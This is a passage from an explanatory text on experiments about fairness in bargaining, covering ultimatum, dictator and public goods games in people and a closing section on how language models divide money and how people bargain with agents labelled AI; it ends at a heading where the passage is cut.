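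Answers differ even between questions that are both about needs. In another question, Jones needs one vitamin, found only in grapefruit, and uses some of a second vitamin, found only in avocados, to absorb it. Smith needs only the second vitamin. The possible pairs of benefits are the same as in the first question. Of the 110 people asked, 37 per cent chose the division that gave Jones and Smith equal benefits, and 38 per cent gave Jones twice as much benefit as Smith. In the first question, these figures were 82 and 2 per cent. Because Smith has no use for grapefruit in the second question, giving all of them to Jones and splitting the avocados may have seemed an obvious way to be fair.

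Professional economists and economics students in Israel and the United States gave almost the same answers to the first question as the university applicants. People with no stake in a division can therefore agree widely about what is fair, although these results provide little evidence about people from very different societies. The respondents' answers also don't show what Jones and Smith would accept if they bargained over the fruit themselves.

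### Paying for contributions or dividing equally

The Shapley value rewards people for what they add to a group, which an equal split ignores. In *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, de Clippel and Rozen (2013) asked 89 people to divide money among three others, who had earned objects by answering quiz questions. Some objects, such as a left shoe and a right shoe, were worth money only when combined. The deciders knew what each combination of recipients could earn. They received a fixed payment for each decision, so they couldn't gain by favouring anyone.

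Across seven such problems, the average division was about 38 per cent of the way from an equal split to the Shapley value. For Greta's bakery, where the Shapley value gives her 50 dollars and each baker 20, this would be about 37.60 for Greta and 26.20 for each baker. In one of the problems, two people could earn 60 dollars together and the third added nothing, so the third person's Shapley value was zero. A division at the 38 per cent average would still give that person about 12.40 dollars.

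The deciders mostly treated people in identical positions alike and gave more to those who contributed more, but they tended to give something even to people who added nothing. Individuals disagreed, and the mix of opinions changed from one problem to the next. The averages were much more consistent, but there were only 14 independent numbers to explain. In a later version, de Clippel and Rozen (2020) added three treatments. A mixture of the two rules still described the choices well, although the weight on each depended on the context.

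These results give the principles view some support, since people with nothing to gain respected several of the axioms. But these people balanced two principles, and no axiom determines how much weight each should get. The results also count against models in which people care only about how the final amounts compare. In such models, what two of the three could have earned without the third should make no difference, but many deciders took it into account.

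### Fairness in different societies

Most of these experiments used university students, who may have learned similar standards. In the 1990s, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran ultimatum games with the Machiguenga, who farm and forage in the Peruvian Amazon. Proposers offered about 26 per cent of the money on average, and responders refused only one of 21 offers. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), by Henrich and colleagues, compared 15 small-scale societies. Average offers ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga to 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. In two groups in Papua New Guinea, responders often refused offers of more than half. Accepting a large gift there can create an obligation to repay it later.

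Offers were higher in societies where people traded more in markets and where making a living depended more on cooperation with people outside the family. These two factors explained about two thirds of the differences in offers between societies. Henrich and colleagues repeated the work with more uniform methods and reported in 2010 that offers again rose with market involvement. The differences are smaller among the places where economists usually run experiments. In 2004, Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen combined the results of 37 papers and found that offers averaged 40 per cent and did not differ significantly between regions.

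The convention view predicts such variety, and the preference view can describe it by giving people in different societies different values of α and β. But culture must then explain where those values come from. The results rule out the idea that everyone sees the same split as fair, though they don't show that all the splits are equally just. The Machiguenga and the whale hunters may also have understood the game differently, since a gift from a visiting researcher is unlike food that people have worked for.

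Culture may not explain all the differences either. Lamba and Mace (2011) studied 16 villages of a single people, the Pahari Korwa of central India, using a game in which players could contribute to a common fund. Cooperation varied about as much between these villages as it had between different societies in earlier studies. Most comparisons had sampled only one population from each society, so differences attributed to culture could easily have come from local conditions.

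### Fairness as each side sees it

People who share a culture can still disagree about what is fair when they have different interests. In one experiment reviewed in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997), pairs of students played the two sides of a real lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Both sides read the same documents. They then privately guessed what the judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy, and stated what they thought was a fair settlement. The students playing the motorcyclist guessed about $14,500 more than those playing the driver, and their fair settlements were about $17,700 higher.

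In another version, some students learned which side they were on only after reading the documents. They settled 94 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for those who knew their side from the start. The students who knew early probably noticed and remembered the evidence that helped them.

Real negotiators may do something similar. Teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania often compare their district's wages with those in similar districts, and the districts the unions listed as similar had higher average salaries than those the boards listed. Both sides accepted the principle that teachers in similar districts should earn similar amounts, but each applied it in its own favor.

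This makes it less likely that a shared principle or convention will prevent disputes. A principle works best when there is only one obvious way to apply it, as with a dollar divided between two strangers. The students' private guesses were biased even though accuracy earned them money, so at least some of them sincerely believed that their own side deserved more. The strategy view explains why people exaggerate what they are owed, but not this sincere bias. Telling students about the bias and asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case reduced the share of pairs that failed to settle from 35 per cent to 4 per cent.

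## Evidence on what rejections and gifts reveal

Haggling makes it hard to separate what people want from what they expect the other side to accept. The ultimatum game avoids much of this difficulty because a responder such as Mona only has to say yes or no. Her refusal of 20 dollars could still come from a lasting dislike of inequality, a social norm about how to treat people, a habit of protecting her reputation, or a misunderstanding of the game. Experimenters have tried to tell these explanations apart by changing one feature of the game at a time.

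### The first ultimatum experiment

Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first ultimatum experiment in 1982. Inexperienced players divided between 4 and 10 German marks. According to Falk, in *Experimental and behavioral economics*, the 21 proposers offered 37 per cent on average, and seven of them offered half. When experienced players repeated the game a week later, the average offer fell to 32 per cent, only two proposers offered half, and responders rejected five of the 21 offers.

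Later experiments produced similar results. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, found an average offer of 40 per cent and an average refusal rate of 16.2 per cent. Güth and Kocher add that responders almost always accept offers of 40 to 50 per cent and refuse nearly all offers well below 20 per cent. Given these refusals, a proposer earns the most by offering between 40 and 50 per cent, so a typical offer is about what a selfish person would make if he knew how responders behave.

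### Generosity or fear of refusal

Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, compared ultimatum games with dictator games to find out whether proposers were being fair or cautious. Proposers offered considerably less when the other player couldn't refuse, which they would not have done if they cared only about fairness. The average ultimatum offer was 4.67 dollars out of 10. Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998), in *Dictator game giving*, report that in the 10-dollar dictator game 79 per cent gave something but only 20 per cent gave half, and that the most common gift was 3 dollars. Cooper and Kagel (2009), in *Other Regarding Preferences*, instead describe the most common dictator gift as zero.

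*Social preferences across different populations* combines 96 results from ultimatum games with 144 from dictator games. Offers averaged 41.5 per cent in the ultimatum games and 25.3 per cent in the dictator games, so fear of refusal may account for about 16 percentage points of the average ultimatum offer. The gap was much smaller in poorer countries, although more of the experiments there took place outside laboratories. Individual dictators also differ widely in how much they give. In a 2011 meta-analysis, Christoph Engel found that 36 per cent gave nothing, 17 per cent gave half and 5 per cent gave everything.

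Few experiments have had the same people play both the ultimatum game and the dictator game. *Cooperative Equilibrium beyond Social Dilemmas* reports one in which proposers divided 40 cents in an ultimatum game and also played a dictator game in which they had 30 cents and the other player already had 10. The paper's theory predicts that a person's ultimatum offer will equal their gift as a dictator plus 10 cents, and about 80 per cent of people behaved this way. The rest offered half in the ultimatum game and gave nothing as dictators. The paper treats these people as inconsistent, but a selfish person who badly wanted to avoid a refusal would do the same.

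Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick removed the proposer's fear of rejection in another way. In their *impunity game*, the proposer chose between an even split of 4 dollars and a split that favoured himself. The responder could refuse the uneven split, but the proposer kept his share either way. In the last five of ten rounds, every proposer chose the uneven split and every responder accepted it. When a refusal cost both players their money, only 30 per cent of games ended with an accepted uneven split. Hiding the players' choices from the experimenters raised the figure to 46 per cent, so most of the fairness did not come from a wish to impress the experimenters.

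### Who made the offer, and what else they could have done

Strategy explains offers better than it explains refusals. Anonymous players who will never meet again gain nothing by refusing, so if Mona refuses, she must have another motive. She may dislike having less than Leo, or she may want to punish him for a mean offer. These motives lead to different choices when the circumstances of the 20-dollar offer change.

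| Change to the 20-dollar offer | If Mona dislikes having less | If Mona wants to pay Leo back |
|---|---|---|
| A random draw picked it | She refuses | She accepts |
| Leo could otherwise only have offered nothing | She refuses | She accepts |
| Refusing costs Leo nothing | She accepts | She accepts |

In 1995, Sally Blount asked people for the smallest share of $10 they would accept, before they knew which role they would have. Their average minimum was about $2.90 if the other player made the offer and about $1.20 if a computer picked it at random. Retaliation therefore seems to explain more than half of what they demanded, and a dislike of inequality could explain the rest. But when an uninvolved third person chose the offer, the average minimum was about $3.10, although refusing would then punish a player who had done nothing wrong. People may have objected to anyone deliberately choosing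 an unfair split.

The demands also depended on how Blount asked for them. Cooper and Kagel describe a second version in which people knew in advance that they would be responders. The share willing to accept a dollar or less from the other player rose from under 35 per cent to over 60 per cent. Blount thought knowing their role led people to reason in a more self-interested way.

In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) compared four games in which the proposer could keep 8 points and offer 2. The games differed only in the proposer's alternatives to that split.

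| Proposer's alternative (his points first) | Responders who refused the 8–2 offer |
|---|---|
| 5–5 | 44% |
| 2–8 | 27% |
| None | 18% |
| 10–0 | 9% |

Accepting always gave the players 8 and 2, and refusing always gave them nothing, so under the inequity-aversion formula the four refusal rates should have been equal. About one in eleven responders refused even when the proposer's only other option would have given them less, so at most a small group seems to have refused because of the amounts alone. Many more refused when the proposer could have offered an even split.

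Bolton and Ockenfels tried to explain this without referring to intentions. According to *Fairness in bargaining* (Bereby-Meyer and Niederle, 2005), they suggested that people see the most equal available split as the fair one. An offer of 8–2 is then fair if the only alternative is 10–0, and unfair if the proposer could have offered 5–5. But this does not obviously explain why three times as many people refused when the alternative was 2–8, which is just as unequal.

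Bereby-Meyer and Niederle therefore designed games that kept the possible amounts the same and changed only who received them. Suppose Leo offers Mona 2 dollars out of 10 and keeps 8, and a bystander, Vera, gets 10 dollars if Mona refuses. In the other version, Leo offers Mona 2 dollars and Vera 8, and Leo gets 10 dollars if Mona refuses. In both versions, Mona can accept 2 dollars while someone else gets 8, or refuse and get nothing while someone else gets 10. If she cares only about the distribution of money, she should make the same choice in both.

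Among the 90 participants, responders refused low offers more often when the bystander would get the money than when the proposer would, which suggests they were unwilling to reward someone who had treated them badly. But theories based on intentions didn't explain all the results. A responder who cares only about intentions should ignore the bystander's payment, because the bystander makes no choices, yet responders refused more often when she would get 5 dollars than when she would get nothing.

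Some people also refuse offers when refusing doesn't hurt the proposer, as in the private refusals described earlier. Neither motive in the table explains this. Sen's idea of commitment fits better, because it allows for someone refusing to go along with an unfair offer even if refusing achieves nothing.

### Mistakes, practice and large stakes

Refusing a dollar by mistake costs less than refusing five, so people might take less care with small offers and refuse them by accident more often. Güth and Kocher accept that such mistakes could explain some extra refusals, but not the very high refusal rates for unfair offers. Even someone who chose by tossing a coin would refuse only half the time, and responders refuse the lowest offers far more often.

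*The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games* (Cooper and Dutcher, 2011) combined data from seven papers in which people played repeatedly against different opponents. With experience, responders became more willing to accept high offers and less willing to accept low ones. This is also evidence that refusals of low offers don't come from confusion, because confused refusals should become rarer with practice. Responders were less likely to accept an offer if their previous offer had been larger, which suggests that their standards depended partly on what they had come to expect.

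Larger stakes give people a stronger reason to think carefully and to take the money. When Robert Slonim and Alvin Roth raised the stakes in Slovakia, refusals of offers below half fell from 26 to 14 per cent, while the average offer fell only from 45 to 43 per cent. Larney, Rotella and Barclay combined 31 experiments in *Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers* and found that larger stakes hardly changed ultimatum offers and slightly reduced dictators' gifts. However, proposers rarely make low offers when a lot of money is at stake, so there is little evidence on how often responders would refuse them.

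In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Steffen Andersen and colleagues ran the game in poor villages in north-east India for sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest worth about 1,600 hours of work. To get enough low offers, they pointed out in the instructions that a responder who wanted money should accept any positive amount. Refusals became rarer as the stakes rose, and only one of the 24 responders playing for 20,000 rupees refused. The instructions may have made low offers seem more acceptable, but all the groups heard them, so they can't easily explain why refusals differed between small and large stakes.

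Under the inequity-aversion formula, the smallest acceptable share doesn't depend on the stakes. If Mona refuses 20 dollars out of 100, she should also refuse a fifth of 20,000 rupees, or 320 hours' pay. The Indian results fit Rabin's model better, because in that model money matters more as the amounts grow. They also suggest that people want fairness much as they want other things, and insist on it less when doing so would lose them a lot of money.

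### Gifts that disappear

The other player in a dictator game cannot refuse the dictator's offer, so economists once took gifts as fairly direct evidence of altruism. John List questioned this in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007). He gave each player 5 dollars and gave the dictator 5 more, which the dictator could share. When dictators could only give or keep their money, 71 per cent gave something. When they could also take up to a dollar from the other player, 35 per cent gave. When they could take all 5 dollars, only 10 per cent gave, and more than 40 per cent took everything.

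List assigned people to the versions at random, so it is unlikely that the first group just happened to include so many more generous people. A dictator who prefers giving a dollar to giving nothing has no obvious reason to give nothing just because he could also take a dollar. But the option to take changes how his choice looks. Giving nothing is the greediest thing he can do in the ordinary game, but it seems quite decent when he could have taken the other player's money. In similar experiments, reported in *Dictator game giving: altruism or artefact?* (2008), Nicholas Bardsley also found less giving when dictators could take.

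Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang tested whether dictators would avoid learning what their choices did to the other player. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007), a dictator could choose 6 dollars for himself and 1 for the other player, or 5 for each. When dictators knew these payoffs, 74 per cent chose the even split. In another version, a coin toss decided which of the dictator's two options gave the other player 5 dollars and which gave her 1. Dictators could click a button to find out for free, but 44 per cent didn't. Among those whose 6-dollar option left the other player with 1 dollar, 63 per cent chose it, compared with 26 per cent in the version without the coin toss.

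Under the inequity-aversion formula, a dictator prefers the even split to 6 and 1 if his β is above 0.2. Such a dictator should also want to click, because clicking lets him avoid the unequal outcome without giving up a dollar needlessly. Some dictators in the first version therefore probably gave because they couldn't avoid knowing the effect of their choice, and would have been happy not to know.

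Konow (2000) suggests in *Fair Shares* that people also deceive themselves about what is fair. In his experiment, pairs of students earned money by preparing letters for mailing, and a student, called the dictator, then divided each pair's earnings. Some dictators divided money between themselves and a partner, some between two strangers, and some did both. A dictator gains nothing by cheating one stranger to favour another, so his decision about strangers is good evidence of what he thinks is fair. Konow attributed a substantial part of dictators' unfairness to self-deception, which resembles the bias of the students who argued about the motorcyclist's lawsuit.

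Other dictators may give to look good, even to the experimenter. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues had dictators put money in envelopes so that nobody could tell who had given what. About two thirds gave nothing and fewer than 6 per cent gave half. Bolton and colleagues later found that hiding dictators' choices from the experimenter had no effect, and suspected that differences in the written instructions explained the earlier results. Even if they did, gifts seem to be weak evidence of a stable concern for the other player, because such a concern shouldn't depend much on the wording of the instructions.

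### Social norms and doing what seems right

Instructions can affect refusals too. Croson (1996), in *Information in Ultimatum Games*, had students divide 10 dollars and stated some offers in dollars and others as percentages. When everyone knew the total, an offer of 3 dollars meant the same as an offer of 30 per cent, but responders who saw percentages said they would need more to accept. Percentages may have drawn their attention to the other player's share. When offers were in dollars and responders didn't know the total, proposers took advantage of this and offered 3.57 dollars on average, compared with 4.50 when responders knew it.

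People also judge an offer by what others get. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Social comparisons in ultimatum bargaining*, told some responders the average offer before they decided. This raised both offers and refusals about as much as telling responders the size of the total did. A responder's dislike of having less than the proposer can't explain the extra refusals, since knowing the average doesn't change how much money either player gets. But she can use the average to judge whether the proposer has broken a norm.

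Experience can shape such norms. Herz and Taubinsky found that buyers used to high prices were more likely to see high prices as fair, and that employees used to high wages were more likely to see low wages as unfair. Ownership also matters. When Güth and Reinhard Tietz auctioned the roles in an ultimatum game, people paid about twice as much to be the proposer as to be the responder. Hardly any proposers then offered an even split, and responders typically got about a third of the money. Cox, Friedman and Gjerstad (2005), in *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness*, fitted a model to six data sets and also found that concern for others depended on who seemed to own the money, on status and on past kindness.

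*Do the Right Thing* (2018), by Valerio Capraro and David Rand, used a game in which one person chose between an option that gave everyone the same amount and an option with a larger total. Labels presented the equal option as the moral one to some participants and the larger total as the moral one to others. Participants also played a dictator game or a prisoner's dilemma. In both groups, those who chose the option labelled as moral were more generous and cooperative in the other game.

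If generosity came from a stable taste for equality, people who chose the equal option would have been more generous than the others under both sets of labels. Capraro and Rand conclude that many generous people want to do whatever they think is morally right, and that a label can influence what they think is right. Economists could put this motive in a utility function, but to predict a person's choice they would need to know how she understood the situation as well as the amounts of money.

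### Evidence for stable preferences

Although instructions and labels influence people, most dictators choose consistently within a single experiment. In *Giving According to GARP* (2002), James Andreoni and John Miller asked 176 students to divide tokens several times, varying the number of tokens and how much each token was worth to each player. Giving the other player a dollar might cost the dictator 50 cents in one decision and 2 dollars in another.

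Economists can test such choices for consistency without assuming any particular formula. If Nora chooses division A when she could afford division B, she should not later choose B when A would leave money to spare. About 90 per cent of the students never broke this rule, and most of those who did broke it only slightly. About 23 per cent always kept everything, 14 per cent always made the amounts equal, and 6 per cent always gave the tokens to whoever got more money from them. The other students mixed these motives, but some stable utility function could still represent their choices.

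Adrian Bruhin, Ernst Fehr and Daniel Schunk tested whether such preferences last. In *The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (2019), 174 students each made 117 choices between two divisions of money and repeated the experiment three months later. The researchers used a statistical model to sort the students into groups with similar altruism weights.

| Group | Approximate share of students | Would pay to give a poorer person 1 dollar | Would pay to give a richer person 1 dollar |
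|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | 40% | 86 cents | 19 cents |
| Moderately altruistic | 50% | 15 cents | 7 cents |
| Averse to having less | 10% | Little or nothing | Nothing; would pay to make that person poorer |

The groups' weights changed little over the three months and also helped to predict behaviour in other games, such as games of trust, which is good evidence that people differ in lasting ways. However, nine students in ten put a positive weight on the money of someone richer, and anyone with such a weight would accept any ultimatum offer. Unkind treatment lowered the weights somewhat in this experiment, but a very low ultimatum offer would have to anger people much more than that treatment did to explain why most refuse it. The students chose between divisions that a researcher had written down, which may explain why so few seemed spiteful.

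### Whether numbers from one game predict another

If people's α and β are stable, values measured in one game should predict their choices in another. Salvatore Nunnari and Massimiliano Pozzi (2022) combined estimates from 26 articles and found averages of about 0.43 for α and 0.29 for β. Someone with these values would refuse ultimatum offers below 23 per cent but give nothing as a dictator. Dictators give about a quarter of the money on average, so a single pair of average values does not describe everyone well.

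Fehr and Schmidt (1999) avoided this problem by using the mixture of people described earlier. Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used this work as a case study in what they saw as loose standards of evidence. They argued that ultimatum results don't determine a unique mixture, and that Fehr and Schmidt used a different one in later papers on contracts.

In *On Inequity Aversion*, Fehr and Schmidt (2009) replied that they had never claimed to find the only mixture that fits. They had called their comparison with other games a rather crude first test, meant only to show that the theory might work. The theory also made predictions that did not depend on the mixture. For example, if several proposers compete for one responder, she should get the whole sum however much people dislike inequality. In experiments in four countries, responders got almost all of it.

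Binmore and Shaked are right about ultimatum games, as the earlier calculation of offers shows. Any proposer with a β between about 0.24 and 0.5 would make the same offer to Fehr and Schmidt's responders, so we can learn little about his β from his offer. Each person in an ordinary experiment also plays only one role, so we can't tell from the results whether people who hate having less also dislike having more. That matters for the theory's predictions about common funds, which depend on some people both contributing and punishing those who don't.

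The two sides also disagreed about what should replace the theory. Binmore and Shaked preferred to explain behaviour by social norms that people bring into the laboratory, which repeated play strengthens or weakens. Fehr and Schmidt objected that norms could explain almost any result. Every division in an ultimatum game is an equilibrium, so someone who picks a suitable norm after seeing the results can always account for them. This is a serious difficulty for the norms explanation, but researchers can reduce it by measuring norms before the game, or by changing them as Bohnet and Zeckhauser did.

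In a separate reply, Eckel and Gintis (2010) cited a large body of research that they thought supported inequality aversion. Binmore and Shaked answered that neither reply had challenged their factual claims, and repeated that Fehr and Schmidt's data did not support what they claimed for the theory.

Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann tested the issue more directly in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences* (2011). They measured each person's α from responses in an ultimatum game and each person's β from a modified dictator game, then had the same people play other games. The measured values predicted the behaviour of the whole group fairly well, but they were much worse at predicting what a particular person would do. Fehr and Schmidt's formula may therefore be useful for estimating how often strangers will cooperate, even if it is a poor guide to what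 any one of them will do.

### What an observer can learn from a refusal

If Mona understood the game and nobody will learn what she did, her refusal of 20 dollars shows that she preferred both players getting nothing to accepting that deal in those circumstances. The circumstances include Leo's alternatives, how he described the offer and what Mona thought other people received. An observer can use the refusal to set limits on her α or her altruism weight, but these numbers describe her only if the formula behind them is right. She also might accept the same 20 dollars from a computer.

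Refusals of generous offers are weaker evidence because a larger share of them are mistakes. Suppose one responder in 20 does the opposite of what she intends, half of all responders want to refuse 20 dollars, and a tenth want to refuse 40. Then 95 per cent of those who refuse 20 dollars mean it, compared with 68 per cent of those who refuse 40.

An observer could learn more by asking Mona to decide about several offers in advance. If she refuses 20 dollars from Leo but accepts the same offer from a random draw, she isn't responding only to inequality. If she refuses both, she may dislike having less. The observer could also let her divide some money, preferably with the option to take money from the other player as well as give it.

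Even a full set of such answers wouldn't show that Mona cares more about fairness than someone who accepts. Cara, who owes rent tonight, might take 20 dollars from Leo and resent the offer just as much as Mona does. Refusing would cost each of them 20 dollars, but Cara needs the money more.

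## How AI models divide money and how people bargain with them

Mona can play only so many games before she gets tired or starts to guess what the experimenter is after. Researchers avoid this problem with an AI model because they can make it the same offer hundreds of times, each in a new conversation. Most of their work is on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and are used as chatbots and as agents that act for people. These models often divide money evenly, but it is hard to tell why.

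### Preferences in tests and preferences in play

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) asked whether a model's choices in standard tests predict what it does in games. They first had three models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, each complete 15 choice tasks, such as dividing tokens between itself and someone else or choosing between money and a benefit to the environment. Ten were established tests, including versions of those given to students by Andreoni and Miller and by Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk.

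The models then played three games with a partner. Each game lasted up to five rounds, and in every round both players received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10.

- In the *public goods game*, a contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor, but more than one token to the two players together.
- In the *collective-risk dilemma*, both players may lose part of what they kept if their joint contribution is too small.
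- In the *common-pool resource dilemma*, they draw on a shared stock, which pays less when they crowd it and collapses if they run it down.

Every game also had an environmental outcome that never affected the players' earnings. Abels and colleagues described a model's preferences with the formula

*U* = *m*[(1 − *a*)*X* + *aY*] − *q*|*X* − *Y*| + *nE*,

where *X* is the model's money, *Y* the partner's money and *E* the environmental outcome. The weights *m* and *n* and the size of *q* add up to 1. A positive *q* is a dislike of inequality and a negative one a liking for it. The number *a* is the share of the concern for money that goes to the partner. If *a* is one half, a token for the partner counts as much as a token for the model, which is an altruism weight of 1.

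These numbers are hard to work out from play because different preferences can lead to the same choices. Suppose a contributed token returns 0.5 to the player and 0.9 to the partner, and the partner always copies the player's previous contribution. A selfish player who looks ahead contributes everything until the last round, because for each token she contributes, she loses half a token now and gains 0.9 in the next round. An equally selfish player who thinks only about the current round contributes nothing. Someone who saw only the first round might mistake the player who looks ahead for an altruist.

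Abels and colleagues therefore estimated preferences together with five habits of choice: how much a model discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, how reliably it picks the better option, how much it tends to repeat itself, and how often it chooses at random. For any combination of preferences and habits, they could calculate the probability of each choice the model had made. If the model contributed four tokens and a combination gave that choice a 30 per cent chance, the combination's score was multiplied by 0.3. Combinations with higher scores are more plausible. Each game had 500 scenarios, and the models played 100 of them ten times.

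When the instructions didn't tell the models what to care about, *a* was about one half in the tests for all three models but close to zero in every game. The models also put less weight on the environment in the games than in the tests, and *q* was close to zero in both. The difference in altruism remained in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so poor planning can't fully explain it.

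Estimates from one game generally matched those from another more closely than the test results did, especially for money and the environment. This suggests that the models have fairly stable tendencies, which the usual tests only partly measure. However, the models' partners followed simple rules that the models knew in advance, and each game had only one description, so different wording might have changed the results.

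### Telling a model what to want

Abels and colleagues also wrote 24 profiles that told a model what to care about, such as only its own money, or both players' money and the environment. Across the profiles, intended and estimated weights correlated at between 0.87 and 0.92 in the three games and at 0.83 in the tests. The models followed extreme instructions well but often missed finer differences.

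| Instruction | Intended value | Average estimate in games | Average estimate in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's share of the concern for money (*a*) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Partner's share of the concern for money (*a*) | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Weight on money (*m*) | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Weight on money (*m*) | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Weight on money (*m*) | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

In the games, models meant to put a third of their weight on money behaved much like models meant to put half on it. Models meant to put all their weight on the environment gave it an average weight of 0.98 in the collective-risk dilemma but only 0.42 in the common-pool game.

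More powerful models also do not always divide money as their prompts imply. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) describes ultimatum games in which the prompt made players greedy, fair or selfless. In a later check on four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, selfless proposers did not consistently keep 30 per cent or less, although their instructions implied that they should. The check used only ten games per condition.

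All such estimates assume that a model's choices are consistent enough to represent with a utility function. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on the main assumptions behind such functions. Models that answered at once often violated these assumptions, and did so more often than models that reasoned first. When it reasoned first, the small model Qwen3-4B chose between gambles almost entirely by their average payoff. It would therefore be a poor guide to what Cara wants, since the 50 dollars she needs for rent are worth far more to her than the next 50.

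### Punishing a 16–14 split

Some models enforce equality more strictly than people do. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used a game to compare 1,017 people with 4,068 simulated participants run on GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. In the game, one player divides 30 points with another, and an observer with 10 points can give up some of them to reduce the divider's earnings to zero.

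People punished more often as the division became more unequal, and less often as punishing became more expensive. The models' rate of punishment jumped between 15–15 and 16–14, then stayed high up to 20–10. Cost also affected the models less. In a statistical analysis of what predicted each choice, it accounted for 31 per cent of the total influence for people and between 11 and 28 per cent for the models. GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, behaved more like people.

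A rule that any uneven split deserves punishment explains the jump much better than inequity aversion does. An observer with 10 points is 5 points behind the other two players on average, whether they have 15 each or 16 and 14, so inequity aversion doesn't easily account for the difference. The low sensitivity to cost may simply be because a model has nothing to spend its remaining points on.

Liu and colleagues also found that people and models punished more when they had to rate their emotions during the game, and every model except o3-mini showed a larger increase than people did. All four models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may behave differently.

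### Changing altruism from the inside

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of generous choices inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model whose internal workings anyone can inspect. As a dictator with no special instructions, it gave away 46 per cent of the money on average. Changing one word of the prompt to make the player generous raised this only to 49 per cent, while making the player selfish lowered it to 22 per cent.

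Zhang and colleagues used a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into simpler patterns, called *features*, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. They picked out the 2,048 features that differed most between the generous and selfish versions, about one in 4,000 of the total. Then they reran the generous version with some of these features set to their values from the selfish version. Changing the features most active in step-by-step reasoning reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 1 point for those most active in quick associations and 0.6 points for an equally large random sample of the other selected features.

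This is good evidence that the features help cause the gifts, and the effect carried over to other games. The researchers combined the differences into a single adjustment, which they could apply without telling the model to be generous or selfish. In a *trust game*, a player decides how much to invest with someone who may return none of it. The model normally invested 16 per cent of its money, but it invested 43 per cent when they adjusted it towards generosity and 3 per cent when they adjusted it towards selfishness. The adjustment hardly changed its answers to three numerical puzzles.

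In the ultimatum game, the generous adjustment raised both the model's offers and the smallest offer it would accept. Pure altruism would have lowered that minimum, so the adjustment seems to strengthen something closer to a standard of equal shares than to concern for the other player.

### People offer less to a player labelled AI

The way others treat an AI agent also affects how well it does for the person it represents. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had groups of three people divide 12 points over ten rounds. Any two players could agree on a division and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but all 2,234 participants were people. The table covers groups that contained both labels.

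| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | £0.879 | £0.725 |
| Included in the final agreement | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings when included | £0.996 | £0.873 |

Players labelled AI earned about 18 per cent less than players labelled human. Worse terms accounted for 71 per cent of the difference and exclusion from agreements for the other 29 per cent. The gap began with the first offers. When players labelled human faced one opponent of each kind, they initially offered 3.3 points to the one labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI. Players couldn't see their own labels, so those labelled AI can't have settled for less because of the label.

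Some groups read that the AI acted independently, and others read that it represented a person. The gap was 16 pence a round in the first case and 15 pence in the second. A modest difference is still possible, but the results give little reason to think that people treat an AI better when a person stands to lose.

Godazgar and colleagues leave open whether players thought an AI deserved less or only expected it to accept less. If it was only an expectation, the gap should have narrowed over ten rounds as players learned that these opponents bargained like anyone else, but it showed little sign of narrowing. However, players who keep getting low offers may start to accept them, which would make the expectation come true.

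### Different norms for a model's offers and refusals

Some of this treatment may come from different ideas about what a model should do. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) measured such norms in two experiments with 2,658 participants. People rated how socially appropriate each decision was and earned a bonus if they gave the most common rating. This rewarded them for reporting what they thought others approved of, whatever their own opinion.

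In the first experiment, British participants rated ways for a dictator to divide £10. They rated an even split most appropriate whether a person made the decision or had handed it to a language model. But they rated every gift from nothing to £7 as less appropriate when the model chose it. Even the equal split scored about 0.2 lower on a scale from −1 to 1. The recipient gets £5 either way, so people were judging more than the amounts, perhaps the choice to let a machine decide.

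In the second experiment, a sample of Americans rated how acceptable it was to refuse offers in the ultimatum game. They considered it more acceptable to refuse a model's offer than a person's, but the difference was clear only for offers of more than half. For low offers, the ratings did not differ reliably. In Blount's experiment, by contrast, people would accept considerably less if a computer chose the offer at random. People don't seem to extend the same tolerance to a model that acts for someone, probably because a person still benefits from the low offer.

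People also judged a model's refusals about as favourably as a person's. Leo might therefore resent a stingy offer from Mona's agent and still think it appropriate for the agent to reject one from him. These ratings cover only what people consider appropriate, and people don't always act on such views when their own money is involved.

### Friendly and forceful agents

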